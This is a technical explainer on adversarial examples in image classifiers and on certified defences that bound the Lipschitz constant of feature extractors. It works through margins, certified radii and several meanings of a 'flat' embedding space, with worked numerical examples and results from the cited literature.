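# Lipschitz continuity of neural feature extractors as a defence against adversarial examples, and the case for flat embedding spaces

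## What are adversarial examples, feature extractors and Lipschitz constants?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard case, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph that a neural network had labelled correctly. A person still sees the same object, but the network returns a different label. One family of defences limits how much a small change to the input can change the numbers the network computes from it. This kind of limit is called Lipschitz continuity. Many of these defences apply it to the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector.

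NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first adversarial examples to 2004, when they were used against linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently found a general way to produce them. Training a network involves computing how its error changes with its weights, then adjusting the weights to lower the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the error changes with the input, and adjusts the input to raise the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, after each, pulls the input back inside the permitted range of change. According to NIST, recent attacks that only query a model and read its answers, without access to its weights, often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST also reports that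 some attacks work on physical objects, such as printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition or stickers on road signs.

### How large is a small change?

Let δ be the list of changes to an image's individual pixel values, where each value is between 0 and 1. We can measure how slightly the image has changed by the size of δ. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change, regardless of how many values change.

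The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes of the same change can differ a great deal. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, uses colour images of 32 × 32 pixels with three values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. A common limit for attacks on these images is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, or about 0.031. If every value changes by that amount, the ℓ2 length is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of only 0.5 can change a single value by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. A guarantee in one norm can therefore give only a weak guarantee in the other. For example, a proof that covers every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 2.3/255. The gap widens with resolution. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a change with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 12.2.

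### Extractor and head

In a classifier of this kind, a feature extractor φ maps an input x to a vector φ(x), the embedding, and a head turns the embedding into a label. A linear head computes one weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates per class and picks the class with the highest score. A nearest-prototype head stores one or more reference points for each class and picks the class of the closest point. The head can be replaced without retraining the extractor. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) train a CIFAR-10 extractor, which reduces 3,072 pixel values to 64 numbers, together with a linear head. They then freeze the extractor and fit a prototype head and a support vector machine to the same embeddings. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that leaves as wide a gap between the classes as it can.

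In practice, people often keep the extractor and discard the head, because most of the training computation goes into φ and a good embedding is useful for tasks its trainers did not anticipate. In transfer learning, a developer takes an extractor trained on one set of classes and fits a new head for another set. In self-supervised learning, φ learns from unlabelled data, so there is no classification head at first. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) point out in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* that the usual defences train against attacks on the whole classifier, so they need a head that does not exist yet. A limit on how much φ's output can change for a given change in input depends only on φ. It therefore holds whatever head is attached later, although how much protection it gives depends on the head.

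### The Lipschitz constant

The extractor is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a feature extractor φ is the smallest L such that the distance between any two embeddings is at most L times the distance between their inputs. Both distances are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. If L is 5, an input change of length 0.1 moves the embedding by at most 0.5. Most changes of that length will move it much less, because the bound has to hold for every pair of inputs, including the worst one.

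The Lipschitz constant of a smooth function of one variable is its steepest slope. For example, networks use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve, to map any number into the range from 0 to 1. It is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that 1/4 is the exact constant; earlier papers gave 1, a valid bound but four times larger than necessary. Between inputs of 3 and 5 the curve is nearly flat, and its steepest slope is about 0.045. This is a local Lipschitz constant, the same stretch factor with both points confined to a neighbourhood. Usage varies slightly, and Khan and colleagues fix one point at x and let the other range over all inputs. A local constant is never larger than the global one, and it can be far smaller where the function is nearly flat.

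Some functions have only local constants. The slope of x² grows without limit, so no single L covers the whole line, though between −3 and 3 the constant is 6. Dot-product attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, also has no global constant, because it multiplies quantities computed from the input by one another. Luo and colleagues collect several bounds for attention that hold within a limited region, and these grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that, attention aside, every feed-forward network built from standard layers is Lipschitz. Because these networks all have a constant, the important questions are what its value is and whether it is small.

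For a function with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian matrix J(x) takes the place of the slope. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the embedding changes with input value j. For a very small change δ, the embedding moves by roughly J(x)δ. The distance it moves depends on the direction of δ, because J(x) turns a small sphere of possible changes into an ellipsoid. The stretch along the ellipsoid's longest axis is the largest singular value of J(x), also called its spectral norm. The supremum of this norm over all inputs is the global Lipschitz constant. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers by zero, have no derivative at some points, but the formula still holds because a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere (Rademacher's theorem).

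The exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute because it must hold over all inputs. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. People therefore have to use a bound instead.

### The product rule

The easiest upper bound to compute comes from treating the network as a chain of maps. If one map stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch distances by at most L₁L₂. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, because the fixed vector cancels when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU has constant 1, so for a plain network of linear layers and ReLUs, the product of the spectral norms of all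 the weight matrices is an upper bound. A residual block x + g(x), which adds its input back to the output of g, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of g.

Suppose a network has two layers, each with two inputs and two outputs. W₁ has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so it triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. W₂ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), so it doubles the second coordinate. Their spectral norms are 3 and 2, and the product rule gives a bound of 6. But the combined matrix W₂W₁ has rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), and its spectral norm is 3. The bound is twice the true constant because each layer stretches a different coordinate. A ReLU between the layers would not change this constant, since it only passes each coordinate through or sets it to zero. If W₂ had rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) instead, both layers would stretch the first coordinate, and the combined constant would equal the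 bound of 6.

In general, according to Scaman and Virmaux, the product equals the true constant only if each layer and its activation map the direction the layer stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. They expect these directions to be misaligned in practice, and the error compounds with depth. Ten stacked copies of the first pair above have a true constant of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but the product rule gives 6¹⁰, about 60 million.

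### An early measurement, and how to read it

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and looked for a cause by bounding how much each layer of a trained network can stretch a change in its input. Its main case was AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Leaving out the normalisation layers, their product is about 793,000. The last layer is the head, so the product for the feature extractor alone is about 198,000. Bounds this large leave room for a change too faint to notice to grow, layer by layer, into a large change in the scores.

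Szegedy and colleagues noted that small Lipschitz bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not imply that any exist. Later measurements support this caution about large bounds. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the product bound, which is an upper bound, with a lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm at any point in a sample of real data. For ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, the two differ by around 40 orders of magnitude. The product bound is already about 10²⁷ before training, when the weights are still random.

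The true Lipschitz constant lies between the lower bound and the upper bound given by the product rule. In a toy problem with two input dimensions, Khromov and Singh estimated it by sampling a million points. The lower bound was 136, the dense search gave 144, and the product rule gave 389. Such a search is impossible on ImageNet, so for a smaller residual network, ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms and tested a million blends of them. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. This is decent evidence that the real stretch near ordinary images is close to the lower bound, but it is not a guarantee, since an attacker can pick points that nobody sampled.

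Even an exact Lipschitz constant L is not enough to determine whether a classifier is robust, because L depends on the scale of the embedding. Doubling every coordinate of the embedding doubles L, but halving the weights of a linear head to match leaves every prediction unchanged. A large L is a concern only when it is large relative to the margin, the distance from an embedding to the nearest point where the label changes.

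### Measured robustness and proved robustness

Empirical robustness is accuracy under particular attacks. A researcher runs an attack such as PGD against each test image and counts how many images the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a better attack may succeed where this one failed. Published figures have often been too high. NIST describes one team that tailored attacks to 13 published defences and got past all of them. Khan and colleagues cite a re-test of 49 defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, in which accuracy fell below the published figure in all cases but one, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

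Certified robustness requires a proof that no change to an input within a given distance, called the certified radius, can alter the model's prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. For any given radius and norm, a model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Brau and colleagues stress that a model can be robust without being certifiable, and vice versa. Heavy training may produce a network that is hard to fool but impossible to certify, while a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have radii close to zero.

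Lipschitz methods are usually compared with two other defences. One is adversarial training, in which an inner loop, typically PGD, searches at each training step for the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the model then learns the correct label for the changed image. This is among the most effective empirical defences, but it is slow and the model usually loses some accuracy on clean images. It also does not guarantee robustness, because the inner loop only approximates the worst case.

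Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the majority label. A large majority certifies that no small ℓ2 change to the input can alter that label, and a larger majority gives a larger certified radius. The method works with any classifier, even very large ones, but each prediction takes many runs of the network, and the certificate holds only with high probability. A network with a known Lipschitz constant L needs one run and gives a deterministic certificate. Its certified radius is the margin divided by L, up to a fixed factor that depends on the head.

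## How does a bound on the feature extractor protect the predicted label?

To change the predicted label, an attacker has to push the embedding across one of the head's decision boundaries. If the embedding starts at distance d from the nearest boundary, and the extractor can move it at most L times as far as the input moves, then the attacker has to move the input by at least d/L. The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the effort goes into finding good values for d and L.

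### The composition theorem

Khan and colleagues state the argument as a theorem about a single input x, an extractor φ and a head f. It has two conditions:

- φ is L-Lipschitz around x, which means that ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every input y.
- f keeps its label within a distance ε of φ(x), which means that f(z) = f(φ(x)) for every vector z with ‖z − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε.

If the feature extractor is L-Lipschitz and the classifier gives the same label to every embedding within ε of x's embedding, with L and ε greater than zero, then the whole model gives the same label to x and to every input within ε/L of x.

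Let y be any input with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε/L. Because φ is L-Lipschitz around x, the distance from φ(x) to φ(y) is at most L · ‖x − y‖, which is at most ε. The head gives every vector within ε of φ(x) the same label, so it gives φ(y) the label of φ(x).

Khan and colleagues call their theorem "somewhat trivial", but it is useful because it separates the problem into a part about the extractor and a part about the head. Khalid and Paaßen published an earlier version with the same proof in an April 2026 conference paper, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*. The distances need not be Euclidean, as long as L and ε use the same distance between embeddings.

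The proof uses the Lipschitz condition only for inputs within ε/L of x. A constant L that holds only within some distance R of x is therefore enough, and the certified radius is then the smaller of R and ε/L.

### The margin of a linear head

The theorem takes ε as given, but for common heads there is a formula for it. A linear head gives class k the score sₖ(z) = wₖ · z + bₖ, where wₖ is a vector of weights and bₖ a fixed offset. Suppose class c has the highest score at the embedding z. Its lead over class k is

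s_c(z) − sₖ(z) = (w_c − wₖ) · z + b_c − bₖ.

If the embedding moves by a vector v, the lead changes by (w_c − wₖ) · v. The size of this change is at most ‖w_c − wₖ‖ · ‖v‖, and it reaches that value when v lies along w_c − wₖ. The shortest move that brings the lead to zero therefore has length

(s_c(z) − sₖ(z)) / ‖w_c − wₖ‖.

This is the distance from z to the hyperplane on which classes c and k tie. The embedding margin ε is the smallest such distance over all classes k other than c. This margin is exact, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) note in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Their more general bound reduces to this formula for linear classifiers. Two classes tie at distance ε, so the guarantee covers only moves shorter than ε.

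The nearest boundary may be with a class other than the one with the second-highest score. If c leads one class by 1 and their weight vectors differ by a length of 2, the boundary between them is 0.5 away. If c leads another class by 2 but their weight vectors differ by a length of 8, that boundary is only 0.25 away. The formula therefore has to be applied to every other class.

In the sense used here, a linear head with the usual training has a margin at every input, although Khan and colleagues write that it has none of its own. But the usual training loss rewards a large lead in the scores, and longer weight vectors can increase that lead without moving the boundary.

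### The margin of a nearest-prototype head

For a nearest-prototype head, let d₁ be the distance from the embedding to the closest prototype of the predicted class, and d₂ the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. If the embedding moves by a distance r, the triangle inequality limits both changes: the first distance rises to at most d₁ + r, and the second falls to at least d₂ − r. The label cannot change while d₁ + r is less than d₂ − r, so the head keeps its label for every move shorter than

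(d₂ − d₁) / 2.

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proves that this half-difference is a tight lower bound on the size of a successful attack, meaning that in some cases an attack of that size succeeds. The proof covers distances that come from a norm or a seminorm. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that the triangle inequality is enough, so the result also holds for distances that don't come from a norm.

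With Euclidean distances we can usually do better. The boundary between a prototype p of the predicted class and a prototype q of another class is the hyperplane halfway between them. If z is at distance d₁ from p and d₂ from q, its distance to that hyperplane is

(d₂² − d₁²) / (2‖p − q‖) = (d₂ − d₁)/2 × (d₂ + d₁)/‖p − q‖.

The last factor is at least 1 because the path from p to q through z cannot be shorter than the straight line. The half-difference therefore never exceeds the true distance, and the two are equal only when z lies on the segment between the prototypes. If p is at (0, 0) and q is at (4, 0), an embedding at (1, 0) has distances 1 and 3, and both formulas give 1. An embedding at (1, 3) is just as far from the boundary, but its distances are 3.16 and 4.24, so the half-difference is only 0.54. Voráček and Hein prove that the hyperplane bound is also at least as good when classes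 have several prototypes, and a simple version of it takes no more computation than the half-difference.

A Euclidean head with one prototype per class, the kind Khan and colleagues use, is equivalent to a linear head. The squared distance from z to a prototype pₖ is ‖z‖² − 2pₖ · z + ‖pₖ‖², and ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the closest prototype is the one with the highest linear score 2pₖ · z − ‖pₖ‖². The formula for linear heads therefore gives the exact margin, and the half-difference that Khan and colleagues report understates how far z can move before the predicted label changes.

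### A worked example

Suppose an extractor with Lipschitz constant L = 4 embeds a CIFAR-10 image, and a linear head scores the predicted class 1.5 above the class with the nearest decision boundary. If the weight vectors of these two classes are 2.5 apart, the embedding margin is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A prototype head with distances of 0.9 and 2.1 to the two nearest prototypes would give the same margin, (2.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.6. In both cases, the certified radius is 0.6/4 = 0.15.

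A common test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141, so this image just passes. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255, however, can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, nearly twelve times the certified radius. The certificate covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.7/255, less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. With L = 4, certifying a radius of 1.74 would require an embedding margin of about 7.

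Dividing every coordinate of the embedding by ten leaves the predictions the same if the linear head's weights are multiplied by ten, or the prototypes' coordinates are divided by ten. The lead is still 1.5, but the weight vectors now differ by 25, so the linear margin is 0.06. The prototype distances become 0.09 and 0.21, and half their difference is also 0.06. L falls by the same factor of ten, to 0.4, so the radius does not change.

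| Embedding multiplied by | L | Embedding margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1/10 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Dividing an extractor's output by a known finite Lipschitz constant L makes the extractor 1-Lipschitz. This doesn't increase the certified radius, which depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained classifier's scores by one number so that its confidence matches its accuracy. The division scales the score margin and the Lipschitz constant equally, so it can improve the confidence values but not the certified radius.

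The same problem appears when training forces L down. Khan and colleagues point out that a tighter limit also pulls embeddings closer together, which shrinks the distances that make up the margin, so the radius does not simply grow as 1/L. A small L helps only if the embeddings of different classes stay apart. An extractor that maps every input to the same vector has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and no attack can change its label. But on CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time at every radius.

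Giving every embedding a length of 1 is one way to fix the scale. Yang and colleagues analyse an ideal case, which trained networks can approach, where each class collapses to one point and the points are as far apart as possible. A linear head aligned with the points then has a margin of half the distance between two of them. By their formula, this is about 0.75 for ten classes and 0.71 for a thousand. With ten classes, L could then be at most about 5.3 to certify a radius of 36/255, and at most about 0.43 to certify a radius of 1.74. Real embeddings scatter around their class's point, so many have smaller margins and need a smaller L.

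### The score-margin certificate

Most work on certified networks divides the lead in the scores by a constant for the whole network, head included. Let F(x) be the vector of all class scores, L_F its Lipschitz constant, and M(x) the lead of the highest score over the second-highest. In ℓ2, the label cannot change within

M(x) / (√2 · L_F).

Brau and colleagues present this as the main result of their tutorial. The √2 arises because the shortest move that closes a lead lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount a. That move has length √2 · a and closes a lead of 2a, so a move of length r closes a lead of at most √2 · r. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives the general factor for other norms. For ℓ∞ the radius is M/(2L_F), with L_F also measured in ℓ∞. The paper also shows that the Lipschitz constant and the scores alone cannot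 guarantee a larger radius, because some functions with the same constant and scores reach a tie at exactly the certified distance.

This is the composition theorem with the network split one layer later, so that the extractor is the whole score function and the head only picks the largest coordinate. Such a head is a linear classifier with weight vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, any two of which are √2 apart.

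If W is the weight matrix of the original linear head and L is the extractor's constant, the product rule gives the bound L_F ≤ ‖W‖ · L for the whole network. Any two rows of W differ by at most √2 · ‖W‖, so with this bound the embedding margin gives a radius at least as large as the score margin does. For example, two classes might have weight vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). The shared 10 adds the same amount to both scores, so it does not affect the label, but it raises ‖W‖ to about 14.1. The score certificate's radius is the lead divided by 20L, while the embedding certificate's is the lead divided by 2L, which is ten times larger. The score certificate can still give the larger radius if L_F comes from a tighter bound than the product rule.

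A large score margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual network, with a 1-Lipschitz classifier around one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's score margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz model has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a score margin of only 0.34.

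### A bound from the Jacobian near the input

Yang and colleagues derive a similar bound from the extractor's Jacobian. Let m(x) be the lead of class c over class k at the input x, and suppose that adding δ, a change of length at most R, turns the label from c to k. The lead at x + δ is then zero or negative, so the lead has fallen by at least m(x) along the straight line from x to x + δ.

At a point y on that line, the chain rule gives the gradient of the lead as J(y)ᵀ(w_c − wₖ). For each unit of distance, the lead can fall by at most ‖J(y)‖ · ‖w_c − wₖ‖. Over the whole line it can fall by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖w_c − wₖ‖ times the largest value of ‖J(y)‖ within distance R of x. Since this has to be at least m(x),

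‖δ‖ ≥ [m(x) / ‖w_c − wₖ‖] × 1 / max ‖J(y)‖, with the maximum over ‖y − x‖ ≤ R.

The term in square brackets is the distance from the embedding to the hyperplane between c and k. The smallest value over all k is the embedding margin divided by the largest factor by which the extractor stretches distances near x.

In the paper, the bracketed distance is the embedding's length times the cosine of its angle to w_c − wₖ. That angle depends on the head, so someone who trains only the extractor has to reduce the Jacobian norm instead. One remark in the paper mistakenly associates robustness with an increase in the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which is the square of the Jacobian norm. The lemma supports the opposite conclusion, and the paper's training penalty pushes the norm down.

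The lemma covers only changes of length R or less. It extends a theorem by Hein and Andriushchenko, who make this limit explicit by defining their certified radius as the smaller of R and the bound. They choose the R that makes this radius largest, because an R that is too small caps the radius, while one that is too large lowers the bound by including steep regions in the ball of radius R.

Their theorem also uses the size of J(y)ᵀ(w_c − wₖ) directly in the denominator, where Yang and colleagues use the product of two norms. The direct form is never larger than the product, so it never gives a smaller radius. Suppose an extractor stretches one direction by 4 and all others by 1, and the head separates two classes along an unstretched direction. With an embedding margin of 0.6, the product form gives a radius of 0.15 and the direct form gives 0.6. The advantage of the product form is that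 its Jacobian term can be reused with a new head, which may well separate its classes along the stretched direction.

Both proofs assume that the network has continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) removes this assumption. It divides the lead over each class by a Lipschitz constant for that lead and takes the smallest result. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem is a special case.

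### Why a local constant can give a larger radius

A good classifier's output should change little within a class and sharply between classes. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of such a function, because the steep transitions between classes determine the constant even for inputs far from them.

Suppose a one-dimensional feature extractor φ(x) is −1 for inputs below −0.05 and 1 for inputs above 0.05, with a straight line of slope 20 in between. The head's boundary is at φ = 0. The input x = 0.5 has an embedding of 1, so its embedding margin is 1. Its true distance to the boundary in input space is 0.5.

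| Constant | Value | Certified radius at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope anywhere | 20 | 0.05 |
| Largest stretch between x and any other input | 3.64 | 0.275 |
| Steepest slope within 0.45 of x | 0 | 0.45 (the cap R) |
| Largest stretch between x and inputs within 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The global constant certifies a tenth of the true distance. The local constant in the second row, which follows Khan and colleagues' definition, certifies more than five times as much. In the fourth row, the certified distance equals the true distance.

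Gains in practice are likely to be smaller than in this extreme case. Hein and Andriushchenko found local bounds up to 8 times smaller than the corresponding global ones in experiments with kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. For the same lead in the scores, a constant 8 times smaller gives a radius up to 8 times larger.

A local constant that is certain to hold is difficult to compute, because it must bound the stretch at every point of a ball, and in 3,072 dimensions no sample can cover the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko give explicit formulas for their two model types, but they warn that the computation grows rapidly with the number of layers. The Jacobian norm at x alone is quick to compute and can guide training, but it doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same around x. In the example above the norm is zero, which would imply an infinite radius. A global constant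 needs computing only once for all inputs, which makes it attractive in practice even where it is pessimistic.

### When the value of L is too low

Because L is in the denominator of ε/L, overestimating it weakens the certificate, but underestimating it makes the certificate false. Khan and colleagues only sample the stretch around training images, so they call their measured robustness empirical and do not treat ε/L as a certified radius.

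Even methods designed to provide proofs can underestimate L. The power method, a standard way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler, Syeda and Murray of the reference code for GloRo, a method for training certified networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, yet attacks within that distance succeeded more often than the certificates allowed. The certificates failed because the code did not meet the conditions of the theorem, which was itself sound.

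### A certificate shows stability, not correctness

These proofs show that inputs near x get the same label the model gives x, whether or not that label is correct. If the model confidently labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, the embedding may lie far from every boundary, and the certificate then guarantees that the model will also label every slightly altered copy as a cat. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the model to have the true label when it makes the prediction.

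Certified accuracy on a test set takes the true labels into account. Chiron and colleagues set the certified radius to zero whenever the prediction is wrong, and Voráček and Hein do the same with the size of the smallest successful attack. In deployment, a user can compute the same radius for a new image but has no label to check. The radius then shows how far an attacker would have to move that image to change the model's answer, and the user needs other evidence that the answer was right.

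## What does it mean for an embedding space to be flat, and why might that help?

For a given margin, the certified radius grows as the extractor stretches small input changes less, so an embedding that barely moves with the input seems desirable. Researchers often describe such behaviour as flat, but the word has no settled definition. Different authors apply it to the embedding, the loss, the decision boundary or the training data, and a network can be flat by one measure and not by another. Applied to an embedding space, it has four main meanings:

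- Small slope: a small change to the input barely moves the embedding. The Jacobian norm measures this.
- Low curvature: the slope changes slowly from one input to the next, so the extractor is nearly linear around each input. Second derivatives measure this.
- Distance preservation: the extractor stretches every direction by the same factor, ideally 1, so distances between embeddings match distances between inputs.
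- Zero intrinsic curvature: the embeddings lie in ordinary Euclidean space and not in a curved space such as hyperbolic space.

Other work calls a loss flat when it changes little as the network's weights change. Relative sharpness is one measure of this flatness. Adversarial attacks change the input rather than the weights, so connecting this kind of flatness to adversarial examples requires a further argument. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) makes such an argument for attacks on a network's explanations, not on its labels.

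### Four small maps

Simple functions of one number show how far these meanings can come apart.

| Map | Largest slope | Largest second derivative | Effect on distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → 10x | 10 | 0 | All grow tenfold |
| x → 0.01 sin(100x) | 1 | 100 | No two outputs differ by more than 0.02 |
| x → (cos x, sin x) | 1 | 1 | Preserved along the circle, shorter straight across |
| x → 0 | 0 | 0 | All become zero |

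A map's curvature does not determine how far an attack can move its output. The map x → 10x has no curvature, but it turns an input change of 0.1 into an embedding change of 1. The wave 0.01 sin(100x) bends sharply, yet no attack can move its output by more than 0.02. The map x → (cos x, sin x) wraps the number line around a circle. It preserves length along the curve, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but its image is curved and the inputs 0 and 2π land on the same point. The constant map has the smallest possible slope, but it is useless because it sends every input to the same point.

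Intrinsic curvature depends only on distances measured along a surface. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube bends it without stretching it, so those distances stay the same. The tube therefore has zero intrinsic curvature, like the flat sheet, although it looks bent from outside.

Only the slope appears in the certified radius ε/L, and it matters only relative to the margin. Low curvature and distance preservation can help indirectly, by keeping the slope small around an input or by stopping the embeddings from collapsing together.

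### Slope and direction

The Jacobian norm gives the largest stretch at an input but not the direction in which it occurs. For a small change δ, the square of the distance the embedding moves is about

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ.

The matrix G = JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which measures how far a small change in the input moves the embedding.

G is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. If δ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, then

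‖Jδ‖² = λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + ….

The squares a₁², a₂², … add up to ‖δ‖², so for a given length of δ, the weighted sum λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + … is largest when δ lies entirely along the top eigenvector, v₁. A small change in this direction therefore moves the embedding furthest, by √λ₁ (the spectral norm of J) per unit of input change.

If J has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), then G has eigenvalues 9 and 1. An input change of length 0.1 moves the embedding by 0.3 if the change is along the first input coordinate, by 0.1 if it is along the second, and by about 0.22 if it is halfway between them.

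In image networks the directions are far less equal. The CIFAR-10 extractor of Khan and colleagues outputs only 64 numbers, so G has at most 64 positive eigenvalues. In at least 3,008 of the 3,072 perpendicular input directions, a tiny change does not move the embedding, to first order. On average, only about 2% of a random change's squared length lies in the remaining directions. This is one reason random noise does much less harm than an attack of the same length.

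The top eigenvector may not be the direction that most affects the label, since that also depends on the head. It is a natural worst case when there is no head, as in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns from unlabelled data. A VAE's encoder maps an image to a probability distribution over short vectors, and its decoder turns a vector drawn from that distribution back into an image. An attacker looks for a faint change to the image that moves the encoding so far that the decoder returns an image of something else.

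Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, use the pullback metric to find the best direction for this attack. The encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each coordinate, then adds random noise scaled by the spread. Averaged over the noise, the pullback metric is

J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the spread. The cross terms vanish because the noise has mean zero. The best tiny change lies along the top eigenvector of this matrix. In tests on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, a single step in that direction left the images looking almost the same but changed the reconstructions markedly.

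Khan and Storkey then trained VAEs with 50 different settings of a parameter β, which controls how strongly training pulls the encodings towards a fixed bell-shaped distribution. A larger β gave a smaller top eigenvalue, and the attacker needed a larger step to do the same damage, but the reconstructions were blurrier. They also report the entropy of the eigenvalues and interpret a low value as a sign that the stretch is similar in all directions. This interpretation is doubtful, because if the eigenvalues are scaled to add up to 1, entropy is highest when they are all equal. Without scaling, the score mixes their size with their spread, so the top eigenvalue is more reliable evidence in either case.

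They also tried mixup, which trains on blends of two images. A penalty pushes the encoder to map each blend to the same blend of the two images' encodings, as a linear map would. They describe the result as a flatter latent space. The penalty aims at low curvature, but it also lowered the top eigenvalue on both data sets they tested.

### Flattening the data

Natural images occupy a thin region of pixel space, often called the data manifold. A classifier's loss gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the loss fastest, usually points away from this region, because the classifier can respond strongly to directions in which real images hardly vary. Li, Cheng and colleagues, in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, measured this with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the training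 images vary along them. On CIFAR-10, the top 300 of the 3,072 directions contain 96.85% of the images' variation but only 4% of the squared length of the loss gradient in an ordinary DenseNet, a type of convolutional network.

Their remedy is to flatten the data manifold. Before training, they project each image onto the top 300 or 800 directions, which removes the small-scale detail the network would otherwise use. A further version also adds strong noise in the next ten directions so that the network learns to ignore them. At test time, the network receives unmodified images. The table gives their DenseNet results and the average length of the smallest successful ℓ2 attack they found. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

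| Training | Test error | Mean gradient norm | Mean attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 0.248 | 0.090 |
| Top 800 directions | 6.97% | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| Top 800, plus noise | 8.82% | 0.140 | 0.208 |
| Top 300, plus noise | 16.53% | 0.060 | 0.308 |
| TRADES | 21.22% | 0.009 | 0.664 |

Adding noise to the 800-direction version made the average gradient slightly larger, yet attacks had to be longer. Li and colleagues conclude that the gradient's direction matters more than its size. The TRADES result in the last row suggests the opposite. TRADES had by far the smallest gradient, and attacks on it had to be by far the longest, although a smaller share of its gradient lay in the top 300 directions than of the gradient of their 300-direction model with noise.

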